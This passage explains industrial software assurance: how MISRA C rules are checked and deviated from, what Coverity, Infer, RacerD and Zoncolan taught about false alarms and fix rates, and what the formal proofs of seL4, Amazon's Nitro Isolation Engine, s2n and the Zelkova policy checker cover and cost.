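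| Edition or amendment | Rules | Directives | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 127 | none | A common rule set for car software |
| 2004 | 142 | none | Feedback from users, many outside the car industry |
| 2012 (published in 2013) | 143 | 16 | Support for the 1999 version of C |
| Amendment 1 (2016) | 156 | 17 | Security |
| Amendment 2 (2020) | 158 | 17 | First guidance on the 2011 version of C |
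| Amendment 3 (2022) | 182 | 18 | More features of the 2011 and 2018 versions |
| 2023 | 200 | 21 | Programs with several threads, and all earlier amendments |

The number of rules in MISRA C only roughly measures how much the standard demands. MISRA explains that for the 2004 edition, the working group split complex rules so that each covered one issue, which raises the count without necessarily forbidding anything new. The same edition removed the option of complying without a checking tool.

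MISRA C grew by 62 guidelines between its 2012 and 2023 editions, mostly to cover features that C gained in 2011 or 2018. Another fourteen of the 62 came from the security amendment, which completed MISRA C's coverage of an international standard for secure C code.

The latest edition, MISRA C:2025, changed much less. LDRA's *MISRA C 2025* (2025), also from a tool vendor, lists four new guidelines and two deleted ones, whose content moved into other guidelines. The total is now 223, including one that no longer applies by default. Perforce gives 225, apparently because it added the new guidelines without subtracting the deleted ones.

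MISRA also publishes documents that compare its guidelines with other lists. MISRA (2025) maps the current edition to the Common Weakness Enumeration, which security teams use as a catalogue of hardware and software weaknesses. A company can use the mapping to see which of these weaknesses its MISRA checks already address.

### Which rules a tool can decide

MISRA marks each rule as decidable or undecidable. A rule is decidable if an algorithm could determine for every program whether the program follows it. Decidable rules usually depend on information a compiler already has, such as names and types. For instance, one rule requires every function declaration to name its parameters, which a tool can check by reading the declarations.

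Undecidable rules depend on what happens when the program runs. One of them forbids shifts like the one in the example above. A tool can easily reject `i << 32`, but whether `i << n` is safe depends on n, which may come from a sensor or a long calculation. *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2022) counts 37 undecidable rules among the 158 current after Amendment 2. A project may never break 11 of the 37 and needs formal approval to break another 22.

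A tool can decide most of the rules, but the undecidable minority covers many of the most dangerous errors, such as reading a variable before setting it or accessing memory outside an array. The 2025 edition added rules of both kinds. One bans certain variable definitions in header files, which a tool can find in the text. Another forbids reading a member of a union, a piece of memory that can hold different types of data, unless the program has already set that member. Whether it has depends on the path the program takes, so the rule is almost certainly undecidable.

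When a tool cannot determine whether code breaks a rule, it can report nothing, report a violation, or report a separate "caution" so that engineers can tell uncertain cases from definite ones.

Two checkers can therefore support the same MISRA rule and give different results on the same code. Bagnara and colleagues consider tools that report nothing in uncertain cases unsuitable for safety or security work. They add that many tools do not recognise such cases and give only yes or no answers. A checker that supports MISRA C is not necessarily sound, so for undecidable rules a company has to ask the vendor which of these policies its tool follows.

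Another option is to enforce a stricter rule that a tool can decide. For example, MISRA advises programmers not to modify a function's parameters. Finding every modification can require following pointers through the program. If programmers instead declare all parameters constant, the compiler can reject most violations by checking types. Bagnara and colleagues found that several undecidable rules could be replaced in this way without restricting programmers too much.

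A tool can check some rules one source file at a time, but it must read the whole program to check others. A small change to one file can therefore create a violation elsewhere, which a team would miss if it rechecked only the changed file.

### How permitted deviations work

MISRA C lets projects break many of its rules if they follow a documented process. Each guideline belongs to one of three categories:

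| Category | What a project must do |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | Follow it without exception |
| Required | Follow it, or authorise and record a formal deviation |
| Advisory | Follow it as far as is practical, and preferably document any exceptions |

Perforce says most projects will need to break at least one rule. Such an exception, called a deviation, can cover a single line of code or a situation that recurs throughout a project. For common situations, MISRA publishes deviation permits, which describe acceptable exceptions in advance. Some cover code that accesses hardware directly, and others help with automatically generated code.

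A project can make any guideline stricter, for example by treating an advisory one as mandatory. It can also switch off an advisory guideline if checking it would have no value, which is often reasonable for a library that another company wrote without MISRA C in mind. The project must record its reasons in a plan. According to MISRA, its guidance on this process has been mandatory since Amendment 2, so a project must follow it to claim compliance with the rules.

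Code that complies with MISRA C may still contain many violations of its rules. To judge such code, a customer needs both the checker's report and the list of deviations, with the reasons for them.

### Rule sets for C++ and Rust

MISRA published its first C++ rules in 2008, and there were 228 of them. Werner and Wübbeke (2026) report that MISRA C++:2023 has only 175 rules and 4 directives, although it combines the 2008 rules with a separate set from AUTOSAR, a partnership of car companies. The 2023 rules also cover a newer version of C++.

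In March 2026, the engineering society SAE International issued its first recommendations for Rust. *Safety and Cybersecurity Recommendations for the Use of the Rust Language* explains how using Rust can support a safety argument under ISO 26262 for cars or DO-178C for aircraft. It covers the 2021 and 2024 editions of Rust and warns that other editions may need different rules. MISRA has an addendum on which of its C guidelines also apply to Rust. Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project for car software, finds that the addendum overlaps strongly with SAE's recommendations. S-CORE expects SAE to publish the next version in late 2026, so companies that adopt these rules should plan for frequent changes.

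### Why Coverity's customers resisted better versions

Coverity is a bug finder that grew out of academic research and went on sale in 2002. By December 2009 it had about 700 customers, with more than a billion lines of code in total. Its developers describe this history in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey and colleagues, 2010).

Like Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier, Coverity checked code for violations of rules such as "release every lock you acquire". But it was unsound by design. If a feature of the code caused too many false alarms or took too long to analyse, Coverity could ignore it or skip the whole file. This let it find serious errors in millions of lines of unfamiliar code within hours, without requiring programmers to write contracts.

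Some of Coverity's best finds needed little analysis. In the X Window System, which displays graphics on Unix computers, a programmer wanted to check whether a user had administrator rights but wrote `geteuid == 0` instead of `geteuid() == 0`. Without the parentheses, the program compares 0 with the function's memory address, which is never 0. The mistake let any local user take full control of the computer. Coverity found it with a check that one of its developers had written as a quick exercise to learn the tool.

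As a rough rule, Coverity's customers fixed all the errors it found if there were fewer than 1,000. If there were more, they often recorded the existing alarms as a baseline, hid them and dealt only with new ones. Many companies arrived at this practice independently. Bessey and colleagues think it is more sensible than it sounds, because any change to code that has worked for years may break it.

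Perforce recommends baselines for MISRA C too, so that teams with old code can concentrate on new violations. But a baseline is much weaker than a set of deviations, because someone has to examine and justify each deviation, while a baseline hides real errors along with harmless violations without anyone having to review them.

Upgrading the tool could increase the number of errors it reported. At one company, version 2.4 found about 2,400 errors, and programmers fixed roughly half of them. After the company upgraded to version 3.6, the tool reported 3,600. The manager was furious because the upgrade seemed to undo the team's work and because the old version had missed so many errors. Managers wanted error counts to fall over time, and some earned bonuses when they did.

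Some customers responded by never upgrading, while others upgraded and then went back to the old version. Companies that used Coverity as a release gate refused upgrades most often just before a release, when a better tool would have been most useful. Their caution is understandable, because if a gate allows no new alarms, an upgrade can block code that passed the day before.

Customers also objected if an upgrade stopped reporting errors they already knew about, even if it found many others. Coverity therefore tried to keep changes in its results below 5 percent per release, which ruled out some good techniques. Its developers avoided randomized methods and used time limits only as a last resort, since both can give different results on the same code.

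A sound analyser such as Astrée should cause less of this trouble, because a more precise version should mainly remove false alarms. New alarms would be likely only if its developers made it check a new property or fixed a bug in it.

### When users stop reading alarms

In Coverity's experience, a false alarm rate above 30 percent easily causes problems. Users start to ignore the tool and miss real errors among the false alarms. They then trust it less and dismiss complicated errors as false, which lowers their trust further. The developers aimed for a rate below 20 percent in their established checks. The order of the alarms also mattered, because users might reject the tool if the first three or so were false.

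These thresholds come from one company's sales and support work, not from an experiment. They also partly reflect how well users understood the reports. One programmer wrongly insisted that the C standard allows writing one element past the end of an array. Another defended code that used memory after freeing it, because nothing had allocated that memory again in between. Coverity could find concurrency errors without much difficulty, but for many years it left out checks for them because they were hard to explain to users.

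Running time was another limit. Most customers ran Coverity in their nightly builds and required it to finish within 12 hours. Those with more than ten million lines of code reluctantly accepted 24. The developers considered 1,400 lines per minute the minimum speed, which is enough to check a million lines in 12 hours. Checking ten million lines in 24 hours would require about 7,000 lines per minute.

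After each run, users marked the alarms as true or false. Coverity stored these labels and reapplied them whenever the same alarm reappeared, even if the surrounding code had moved. This saved users from judging the same alarm again, but a real error mislabeled as false could stay hidden.

Coverity could also miss errors without anyone noticing. A fault in the early research version made it ignore most uses of arrays for more than nine months. Real code also contains constructs that the C standard forbids but some compilers accept. One such construct in a header that every file included could leave Coverity unable to read any of the files. By early 2009 its developers had made changes in 406 places to the software that reads C and C++ code so that it could handle unexpected constructs. A customer who saw few alarms could not tell whether the code was good or the tool had skipped most of it.

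### How Infer avoids analysing everything again

Infer came from Monoidics, a start-up that Facebook (now Meta) acquired in 2013. It looks for errors such as the use of null pointers, which point to no valid data, in Java, C++ and Objective-C. Facebook's programmers changed the code thousands of times a day, so a tool that had to reanalyze tens of millions of lines after each change would have been too slow.

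Infer solves this with compositional analysis. It examines each procedure by itself and writes a summary, which is an approximate contract that Infer works out without help from the programmer. Consider two procedures:

```
find(id):   if id is in the table, return its record
            otherwise return null

name(id):   r = find(id)
            return r.name
```

Infer first analyses `find` and records that it returns either a record or null. When it analyses `name`, it uses this summary instead of analysing `find` again. Because `r` may be null when `name` reads one of its fields, Infer raises an alarm.

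Suppose a programmer makes `find` faster without changing what it can return. Infer has to analyse the new version, but if the summary stays the same, its earlier results for `name` and every other caller remain valid. If the summary changes, Infer can still skip procedures that do not depend on `find`. It can also analyse unrelated procedures in parallel.

The summaries let Infer find errors that span many procedures. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, an account by the developers, describes one in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A procedure called another that could return null, and the null value came from several calls further down. Infer's explanation of the error had 61 steps. The error was one of 15 that the team reported to OpenSSL, which fixed them all. In 2017 the team also looked at the errors that Facebook's programmers had fixed. For null pointers, errors between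 threads and security problems, more than half of the fixed errors spanned several procedures. A tool that examined each procedure without summaries of the others would have missed them.

A summary leaves out details, so Infer can still raise false alarms. In the example, the rest of the program might call `name` only with values in the table. Infer can also miss errors, because its developers aimed for reports that programmers would act on, not for a proof that no errors remained. Infer is therefore a bug finder, even though its methods come from program verification.

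### The same analysis overnight and during code review

At first the Infer team ran the tool every night on Facebook's whole Android code base. They went through the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 alarms to the programmers who seemed best placed to fix them. The programmers fixed almost none of these alarms, although the team believed that fewer than 20 percent were false, a rate that would have met Coverity's target.

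The team then ran Infer on each code change when a programmer submitted it for review. Infer added its alarms as comments next to those of human reviewers, and programmers fixed more than 70 percent of the reported problems. An early Facebook post gives a figure of about 80 percent.

| | Overnight list | Comments during review |
|---|---|---|
| Code covered | All Android code | The submitted change |
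| Alarms shown | Selected from the whole code base | Only new ones |
| Who received them | Programmers chosen by the Infer team | The author of the change |
| Running time | Over an hour for some apps | 15 to 20 minutes on average |
| Share fixed | Close to zero | Over 70 percent |

Facebook's programmers gave two reasons for the difference. With an overnight list, they had to stop their current work and recall how other code worked, whereas during a review they were already thinking about the code. The list could also go to the wrong person, for example if the code's author had left the company, while the author of a change nearly always had a reason to care about its errors.

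This was not a controlled experiment, because the alarms differed even though the analysis and its estimated false alarm rate stayed the same. The overnight list included problems in old code, and programmers may reasonably hesitate to change code that already works, as Coverity's customers did. The sample was also small, at 20 to 30 alarms. Still, a change from almost none to more than 70 percent is too large to ignore, and it shows that a low false alarm rate was not enough to make programmers act.

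The fix rate also does not measure how many alarms were true. Facebook counted an alarm as dealt with if the author changed the code so that the alarm disappeared. An author might do this to satisfy the tool even if the original code was correct.

Infer compares the code before and after a change so that it reports only new alarms. It identifies an alarm by its type and message but not its line number, so inserting a line above an old alarm does not make it look new. To deal with older alarms, Facebook also ran Infer on the whole code base and organised special events to fix what it found. According to Infer's developers, programmers fixed over 100,000 problems that it reported between 2014 and 2019, most of them during review.

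### What Facebook accepted missing

Facebook chose different compromises for different kinds of error. In 2016 the Infer team began work on a tool to prove that Java programs had no data races. A data race occurs when two threads use the same memory at the same time and at least one writes to it. Ten months later, engineers converting the News Feed in Facebook's Android app to run on several threads asked for help. They could not wait another year for the proof tool, so the team gave up on proof and built a faster bug finder, RacerD.

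Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues (2018) report in *RacerD* that users valued the tool's speed and not having to add annotations before using it. The developers also proved that, under certain assumptions, a theoretical version of RacerD reports only real races. This is the reverse of soundness, since that version can still miss real races.

Programmers fixed more than 2,500 races in the year to March 2018, or about half of those RacerD reported. The fix rate was lower than Infer's, but programmers still wanted the reports because races are hard to track down by other means. That year, people observed only three races in the Android code that RacerD had missed, and it missed them because of faults in its own code. That is encouraging, but many races rarely cause failures, so others may have gone unnoticed.

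Facebook accepted more false alarms from its security tool, Zoncolan, in order to miss fewer vulnerabilities. Zoncolan follows data from untrusted sources, such as a web address, to sensitive operations. In one example, a page inserted a member's ID into the address to which a form would be sent. An attacker could supply `../../users/delete_user/` as the ID, and anyone who submitted the form would then delete their own account. Zoncolan could check all 100 million lines of Facebook's main web code for such data flows in under 30 minutes on a 24-core server.

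Zoncolan routed each type of alarm according to its reliability. It posted very reliable alarms as comments on the code change. For less reliable ones, a security engineer on duty looked at the alarm first and could block the change. The remaining alarms went to a list that security engineers searched when they reviewed a project. Only about a third of the alarm types were reliable enough to use during code review, but over six months these stopped 211 severe problems from entering the code base, compared with 122 that engineers found in existing code with Zoncolan's help.

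Zoncolan's developers knew of about 11 vulnerabilities that it should have reported but missed. This count includes only vulnerabilities of the types it was built to find that someone discovered by other means. Zoncolan detected 43.3 percent of the severe security bugs that Facebook found, more than either manual reviews or outside researchers did.

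## The proofs of seL4 and Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

Facebook accepted that its bug finders would miss some errors. This is harder to accept in an isolation layer, the software that stops programs on one machine from reading or changing each other's memory. A single missed error there can expose every program that runs on it. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that the C code of one such layer, the seL4 microkernel, does what its specification requires. In December 2025 Amazon announced a similar proof for the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps customers' virtual machines apart in its cloud. Both proofs leave out some of the code and assume that the hardware works correctly.

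### Why an isolation layer can be small

The kernel of an ordinary operating system manages files, networks and devices, and can run to millions of lines of code. A microkernel keeps only the functions that need full control of the processor and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. A hypervisor does a similar job for virtual machines (VMs), each of which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system.

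The processor does much of the work of isolation. Each VM uses its own memory addresses, and the hardware looks them up in a table to find the real location:

| VM | Page the VM asks for | Real page in memory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 512 |
| A | 1 | 513 |
| B | 0 | 907 |

VM A cannot read page 907, because no entry in its table points to that page. The hardware checks every memory access against the table, so the isolation layer mainly has to keep the tables correct and stop anyone else from changing them. This takes little code. seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, according to Klein, Derrin and colleagues (2009), and was about as fast as comparable kernels without a proof.

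### How the seL4 proof connects the specification to the code

The proof uses refinement, as the B method does on the railways, but the engineers wrote the C code by hand instead of generating it. From top to bottom, the proof's three levels are an abstract specification in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, an executable model that the team wrote in the programming language Haskell (Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone, 2009, *Experience Report*), and the C code.

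The scheduler, which picks the program that runs next, shows how the levels differ. In simplified form:

```
abstract specification:  pick any program that is ready to run
executable model:        search the queues from highest to lowest
                         priority; take the first ready program
C code:                  follow pointers through the queues in memory
```

The team proved that the C code can do only what the executable model allows, and that the model can do only what the specification allows. So if the specification never lets a blocked program run, the C code never does either. The proof also rules out crashes and unsafe operations in the verified code.

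Refinement alone does not protect secrets. The specification above allows the scheduler to pick any ready program. A scheduler that picked program 1 when a secret bit was 0 and program 2 when it was 1 would satisfy it, but anyone who could see which program ran would learn the bit. The seL4 team therefore also had to prove that the kernel enforces confidentiality and integrity, meaning that programs cannot read or change data without permission.

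The original proof also assumed that the compiler was correct. The team later removed this assumption with an automatic tool that translates both the C code and the compiled program into a common form and checks that they match. Results about the C code then also hold for the machine code that the processor runs. Each type of processor has its own machine code, so a check for one type does not cover another.

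### What the seL4 proof cost

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gave the proof's length as 200,000 lines, or about 3,500 printed pages. The proof covered 7,500 lines of C, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code. By comparison, the SPARK library for red-black trees needed about seven lines of contracts and ghost code per line of code. The seL4 proof did not cover 1,200 lines of start-up code and the 600 lines of assembly, together about a fifth of the kernel.

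The design, documentation, programming and proof took about 25 person-years, or one person-year for every 350 lines of C. At that rate, a million lines would take almost 2,900 person-years, so a team has good reason to keep the isolation layer small. A second project should take less work, because the 25 person-years included developing new research and tools.

By the developers' own comparison, the kernel cost an order of magnitude less to build than a traditional software certification. But the cost of certification also covers an independent assessment, which a proof doesn't replace. Gernot Heiser, one of the leaders of the seL4 project, still lists theorem proving as "very labour-intensive" in his lecture slides (Heiser (2021), in *Verification and seL4*).

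The evidence about the quality of the result is favourable but limited. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* reports that the seL4 developers have observed no bugs in the verified parts of the code. They still test the unverified parts and some assumptions they cannot express formally.

The seL4 project also cites an experiment on the verified C compiler CompCert. Researchers generated random C programs and checked whether compilers translated them correctly. By early 2011 they had found translation errors in every compiler they tested except the development version of CompCert, despite spending six years of processor time testing it. This supports the view that a proof removes bugs that testing would otherwise find, though a compiler is a different kind of program from a kernel.

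### Upkeep and the problem of several cores

A change to the kernel can require changes to the proof. If programmers make a C function faster without changing its results, they may need to repair only the part of the proof linking the C code to the executable model. A new feature usually affects all three levels, along with the invariants that every kernel operation must preserve. The seL4 proof is now much longer than it was in 2009, according to Amazon Science.

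The 2009 proof covered a single-core ARM version of the kernel. On one core, the kernel can finish one request before it starts the next, so the proof can treat each request separately. With two cores, one core can change data while the other is using it. If each core takes ten steps, the twenty steps can occur in 184,756 different orders, and the code must be correct in all of them.

Researchers at Columbia University addressed this problem with SeKVM, a verified version of the widely used Linux hypervisor KVM. Columbia Engineering (2021) called it the first real-world multiprocessor system with a mathematical proof of correctness and security. If so, seL4 had no comparable proof for multiple cores at the time.

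### How Amazon separated isolation from the rest of its hypervisor

Amazon's Nitro Hypervisor has isolated virtual machines in EC2, its service for renting computing power, since 2017. The hypervisor also contains device drivers, business logic and features specific to Amazon's cloud, and it was not designed for verification. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that Amazon moved the isolation functions into a new, smaller component instead of trying to verify the whole hypervisor.

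The idea goes back to John Rushby, who coined the term "separation kernel" in 1981 for a component that enforces isolation but makes no other decisions. The Nitro Hypervisor still decides which VMs to create, where to put them and when to run them, but it can no longer access their memory or registers directly. It must send a request, called a hypercall, to the Nitro Isolation Engine, which checks the request before acting on it. The Engine also controls the tables that map each VM's addresses to physical memory.

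An error in the hypervisor's unproved code should therefore not expose a customer's data, as long as the Engine refuses every improper request. The hypervisor could still stop running a VM, because it handles scheduling.

Amazon wrote the Engine in μRust, a subset of Rust that leaves out features that are hard to reason about. One such feature is dynamic dispatch, in which a program decides while running which version of a function to call. Amazon's engineers could choose these restrictions to suit the proof. Airbus's flight software was also restricted, but Astrée's designers had to work with the code as it was.

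### How the Engine's functions meet their contracts

The main proof is in Isabelle/HOL, like seL4's. Amazon proves that each function always finishes and meets its contract. The proof also rules out run-time errors and invalid memory accesses.

One contract covers the case where a virtual processor sends the Engine a request to turn on that same processor. The processor must already be on to send the request, so the Engine must return the error code `AlreadyOn` and change nothing else. The formal version is far longer than this description, partly because it must specify which earlier checks the request has passed.

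Amazon writes these contracts in separation logic, which can describe regions of memory independently. If a function needs only one region, engineers can prove it correct using that region alone, and the logic guarantees that the function leaves all other regions unchanged. Without this guarantee, every contract would have to list all the memory that the function must not change.

The Engine also has to work on many cores, since Amazon's Graviton5 processor has 192. It uses locks to stop two cores from changing the same data at once. In a ticket lock, each core takes the next number and waits until that number comes up. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) reports that Amazon proved the locks correct with two other tools, Iris and Verus. Verus checks Rust code automatically against a specification, and *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) lists key components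 of the Engine among its uses. Because the locks are proved separately, the result for the whole Engine also depends on how their proofs fit together with the one in Isabelle.

### How Amazon defines confidentiality

Amazon proves confidentiality separately, using a property called noninterference. Suppose an observer can see a machine's public register but not its private one, and the machine runs this step:

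```
if (private == 1)  public = 1;
```

| | Private register | Public register before | Public register after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Machine 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Before the step, the two machines look the same to the observer. Afterwards they look different, so the observer can work out the private value. Noninterference forbids this. If two states s₁ and s₂ look the same to an observer, then the states after any step must also look the same:

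s₁ ≈ s₂ ⇒ step(s₁) ≈ step(s₂)

If this holds for every step, it also holds for any sequence of steps an attacker chooses. For this to hold, the Engine must, for example, erase memory before giving it to another VM. Otherwise, two states that differed only in the old contents would look different to the new VM once it read that memory.

Some information has to leave a VM for the hypervisor to respond to its requests. Amazon's property therefore allows certain declared flows of information and forbids all others. Understanding what the proof guarantees requires reading that list of exceptions as well as the theorem. Integrity requires that an operation on one VM not affect the private state of another.

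### Size, cost and coverage of Amazon's proof

Mulligan put the models and proofs at about 260,000 lines in December 2025, and the total had reached 330,000 by the time Amazon made the Engine generally available in 2026. An ordinary laptop could check about a quarter of a million lines in half an hour, so computing time is no obstacle to rerunning the proof after a change. Amazon's articles about the Engine do not give the number of person-years or lines of Rust, so readers cannot compare its effort per line with seL4's.

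The Engine runs on all EC2 instances (machines rented from Amazon) that use Graviton5 processors, and only on those. Customers cannot turn it off. The first such instances were the M9g and M9gd, which Techzine's *AWS Graviton5 available via M9g and M9gd instances* lists in three American regions and Frankfurt.

Mulligan said in the announcement that the Engine behaves as specified "for all operations", but later accounts describe a narrower proof. Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proof covers the hypercalls that start, run and shut down a VM. In the summary of a 2026 conference talk, Chong, Dockins and colleagues of the verification team add that it covers power management, various utility hypercalls and part of the handling of aborts, which occur when a memory access or instruction fails. They say it does not yet cover the management of PCI devices, such as network and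 storage cards, or the virtual interrupt controller, which passes signals from devices to VMs.

The device code matters because many devices can read and write memory without going through the processor. The processor's address tables do not limit this access, so a second set of hardware controls must. Harold Byun, whose company BlueRock develops a competing hypervisor, NOVA, told Help Net Security (*NOVA microhypervisor brings AMD DMA isolation to shared AI infrastructure*, 2026) that without such controls a compromised driver could read or change arbitrary memory. Customers have to rely on testing and review for Amazon's device code, as they do for other hypervisors, though this does not mean that the code is faulty.

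Amazon's proof also assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. seL4 goes further where the check on its compiled code applies, because it then doesn't have to assume that the compiler is correct. Amazon's proof further assumes that its formal model of μRust matches what Rust code actually does. Amazon generates executable programs from its specifications and tests the implementation against them, which reduces the risk of a mismatch but cannot rule it out.

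Saidi calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, but Columbia had already made much the same claim for SeKVM. Amazon Science makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, describing the Engine as the critical part of the first verified hypervisor *deployed* in a commercial cloud. The proof does not cover most of the Nitro Hypervisor's other functions.

Outsiders have had little chance to check the result. Amazon has published its general proof library, AutoCorrode. PLDI's *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (2026) describes a conference tutorial where Amazon offered exercises from the project. Saidi says Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs. According to Wilson's *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (2026), the security company NCC Group reviewed the Nitro System in 2023, but that was three years before the Engine's launch.

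### What the proofs mean for someone who runs hostile code

Suppose a customer runs a hostile program in one VM and keeps confidential data in another, both on a server with the Nitro Isolation Engine. The proof helps against some attacks but not others:

| What the hostile program tries | Does the proof cover it? |
|---|---|
| Send unusual hypercalls in any order to reach the other VM's memory | Yes, for the verified hypercalls |
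| Read data left in memory by an earlier VM | Yes |
| Use a device to reach the other VM's memory | Not yet |
| Infer secrets from timing or shared processor caches | No |
| Exploit a defect in the processor | No |
| Send data over a network connection it is allowed to use | No |
| Attack another program in the same VM | No |

Much the same is true of seL4, with programs in place of VMs. Whoever builds a system on seL4 decides which memory and communication channels each program may use. The kernel enforces these decisions even if they are unwise, so a program with permission to send data can send secrets.

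The proofs cover the contents of memory and registers but not how long operations take, so they don't rule out leaks through timing. If two programs share a cache, one may be able to tell what the other has been doing from the speed of its own memory accesses. Amazon defends against this through a design rule. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, different customers' instances never share the level 1 and level 2 caches or run threads on the same core complex at the same time. This removes attacks that depend on sharing those parts, but it relies on how Amazon allocates hardware, which the proofs about the Engine's code don't cover.

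The last row of the table matters to companies that run many untrusted programs inside a machine they rent. The hosting company Vercel does this with its Sandbox service, which uses KVM and another layer called Firecracker on whole EC2 servers. Cybernews' *KVM sandbox fail* (2026) reports that Vercel confirmed in 2026 that a researcher had found a way to break out of a KVM virtual machine and take control of the host. Amazon's proof would not have prevented this, because it covers the Engine, not the isolation software that a customer installs.

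## Proofs rerun with every code change at Amazon and Microsoft

A proof covers only one version of the code, and cloud companies change their code every day. Amazon and Microsoft therefore rerun proofs during continuous integration, the automatic building and testing of software each time its code changes. Amazon began in 2016 with its encryption library, s2n. Amazon also uses solvers to check customers' access policies, and tests the code of its policy language, Cedar, against a formally verified model. Microsoft proves new code in its cryptographic library, SymCrypt, with help from AI agents.

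### How the s2n proof works

s2n implements TLS, the protocol that encrypts connections between browsers and websites. Amazon wrote it after researchers found vulnerabilities in existing TLS software. Dodds, in *Verifying Amazon's s2n Library*, puts s2n at 6,000 lines, compared with 70,000 for the TLS part of OpenSSL. Dodds works for Galois, the company Amazon hired to prove s2n correct.

Amazon wanted a proof partly because banks, government agencies and drug companies were moving their systems to its cloud, and a proof gave these customers concrete information about how Amazon secured its services. Amazon also wanted a scattered team of developers to be able to change the code quickly without invalidating the proof.

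Galois began with small, self-contained parts, which is where formal verification works best according to *Formally verifying industry cryptography* (2022). One of them was HMAC, which lets a recipient check that nobody has altered a message. The two sides share a secret key K, and the sender attaches a code computed from the message m:

HMAC(K, m) = H( (K ⊕ opad) ∥ H( (K ⊕ ipad) ∥ m ) )

Here H is a hash function, which reduces an input of any length to a short value of fixed length. The symbol ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, ∥ joins them end to end, and opad and ipad are constants.

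The engineers wrote this definition almost unchanged in Cryptol, a specification language for cryptography. Galois' *Proving Amazon's s2n correct* reports that this reduced reasoning about 103 lines of code to reasoning about three lines of Cryptol. One reason the C code is more complicated is that a network delivers a message in pieces, so s2n needs separate functions to start, update and finish the calculation. The proof has three parts:

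- **The definition is secure.** Without the key, nobody can feasibly distinguish HMAC's output from random bits. The engineers reused an earlier academic proof in Coq for this part.
- **Working in pieces gives the same result.** The main step is to show that processing piece a and then piece b has the same effect as processing a ∥ b at once. The engineers then extended this to any number of pieces.
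- **The C code matches the piecewise specification.** A tool called SAW translates both into formulas, and automatic solvers look for an input on which they differ.

Only the third part depends on the details of the C code, so only that part reruns after each change. If the code doesn't match the specification, SAW gives the developer an example input that shows the mismatch.

SAW has to unroll loops, so each run covers a single message length. TLS allows messages of up to 16 kilobytes, and checking every length would have taken too long, so the engineers chose six lengths that exercise every branch of the code. With six hash functions and three key sizes, the automatic check covers 108 combinations. It took ten minutes on average, within the build service's one-hour limit. Each run covers all possible contents of a message of that length, which no set of tests could do, but the result is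 not a complete proof. It also assumes that the hash functions are correct.

### How often changes to s2n broke the proof

The s2n proofs ran 956 times between November 2016 and the publication of these results in 2018. Engineers had to update them by hand three times, and each time they finished before the code review ended. Many of the 956 runs followed changes to other parts of the library, so the figures do not show what share of changes to proved code broke the proof.

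Many code changes don't break the proof because it checks what a function computes, not how. A programmer can rewrite the inside of a function, or add a field to a data structure for logging, without changing the proof. Changing a function's arguments usually requires a small update to the proof.

A proof tool can also stop detecting errors without anyone noticing, as happened with an early version of Coverity. The s2n team guards against this by running the same proofs on copies of the code with deliberate mistakes, which the tool must reject.

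Verifying HMAC and s2n's random number generator took about three months of engineering work each. Verifying the TLS handshake, in which two computers agree on how to encrypt their connection, took eight months, partly because SAW needed new features. The handshake proof shows that s2n sends and accepts messages only in an order the TLS standard allows. It revealed a bug in s2n, which the developers fixed.

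Proof also makes it safer to use highly optimised code, which is hard to review by eye. Bernardi and colleagues report that an Amazon team optimised its routines for RSA signatures on the Graviton2 processor, raising throughput by 33 to 94 percent depending on key size, and proved that the faster code was still correct. AWS (2024) lists proof times of roughly 4 to 12 minutes for three algorithms in AWS-LC, a later cryptographic library, so these proofs are quick enough to rerun routinely.

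### Zelkova: can anyone outside the account read this store?

Amazon's customers write access policies that determine who can read or change their data. There are far too many for Amazon to review by hand, and simple checks for suspicious text miss some errors because they don't account for how the parts of a policy interact. Amazon's tool Zelkova translates each policy into a formula and checks the formula with SMT solvers, programs that determine whether any values can make it true.

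The following example adapts one from Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. A university stores course files in its cloud account, whose only users are students and teaching assistants (TAs). The policy is:

```
allow  anyone    to read  cs240/*
deny   students  to read  cs240/Answer.pdf
```

The asterisk stands for any text. AWS grants a request if at least one "allow" statement matches it and no "deny" statement does. If p is the person making the request, a the action and r the file, the policy grants exactly the requests that satisfy this formula:

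```
P  =  (a = read  and  r starts with "cs240/")
      and not (a = read  and  p = students
               and  r = "cs240/Answer.pdf")
```

To find out whether anyone outside the account can read the store, Zelkova adds the conditions that describe an outsider:

```
P  and  a = read  and  p ≠ students  and  p ≠ TAs
```

The solver can satisfy this with p = stranger and r = "cs240/Answer.pdf", so the answer is yes. The policy blocks students from reading the exam answers but lets everyone else on the internet read them. If the first statement allowed only students and TAs, P would also require p to be one of the two. No request could then satisfy the formula, which would prove that outsiders cannot read the store.

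Optional conditions also commonly cause mistakes in policies. One of Amazon's conditions requires a request's source to be `mytopic`, but only if the request includes a source. A request without one satisfies the condition, so a policy that relies on it can be open to everyone. Zelkova detects this because its formula covers requests with no source.

Amazon supplies ready-made checks, so most customers never have to write a specification. A later service, IAM Access Analyzer, uses Zelkova to list who has access, so the customer only has to judge whether each item is intended.

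### Zelkova's speed and volume

Wildcards such as the asterisk make these questions very hard in the worst case, but most real policies are simple. Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova answered 99 percent of a million randomly selected questions within 160 milliseconds. Zelkova runs several solvers in parallel and takes the first answer. At the time, Amazon's services called Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day.

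Amazon has since reported a billion solver queries a day. The University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* gives about the same figure for one solver, cvc5, across several Amazon products. Neither figure is directly comparable with the earlier one, because a single call to Zelkova starts several solvers.

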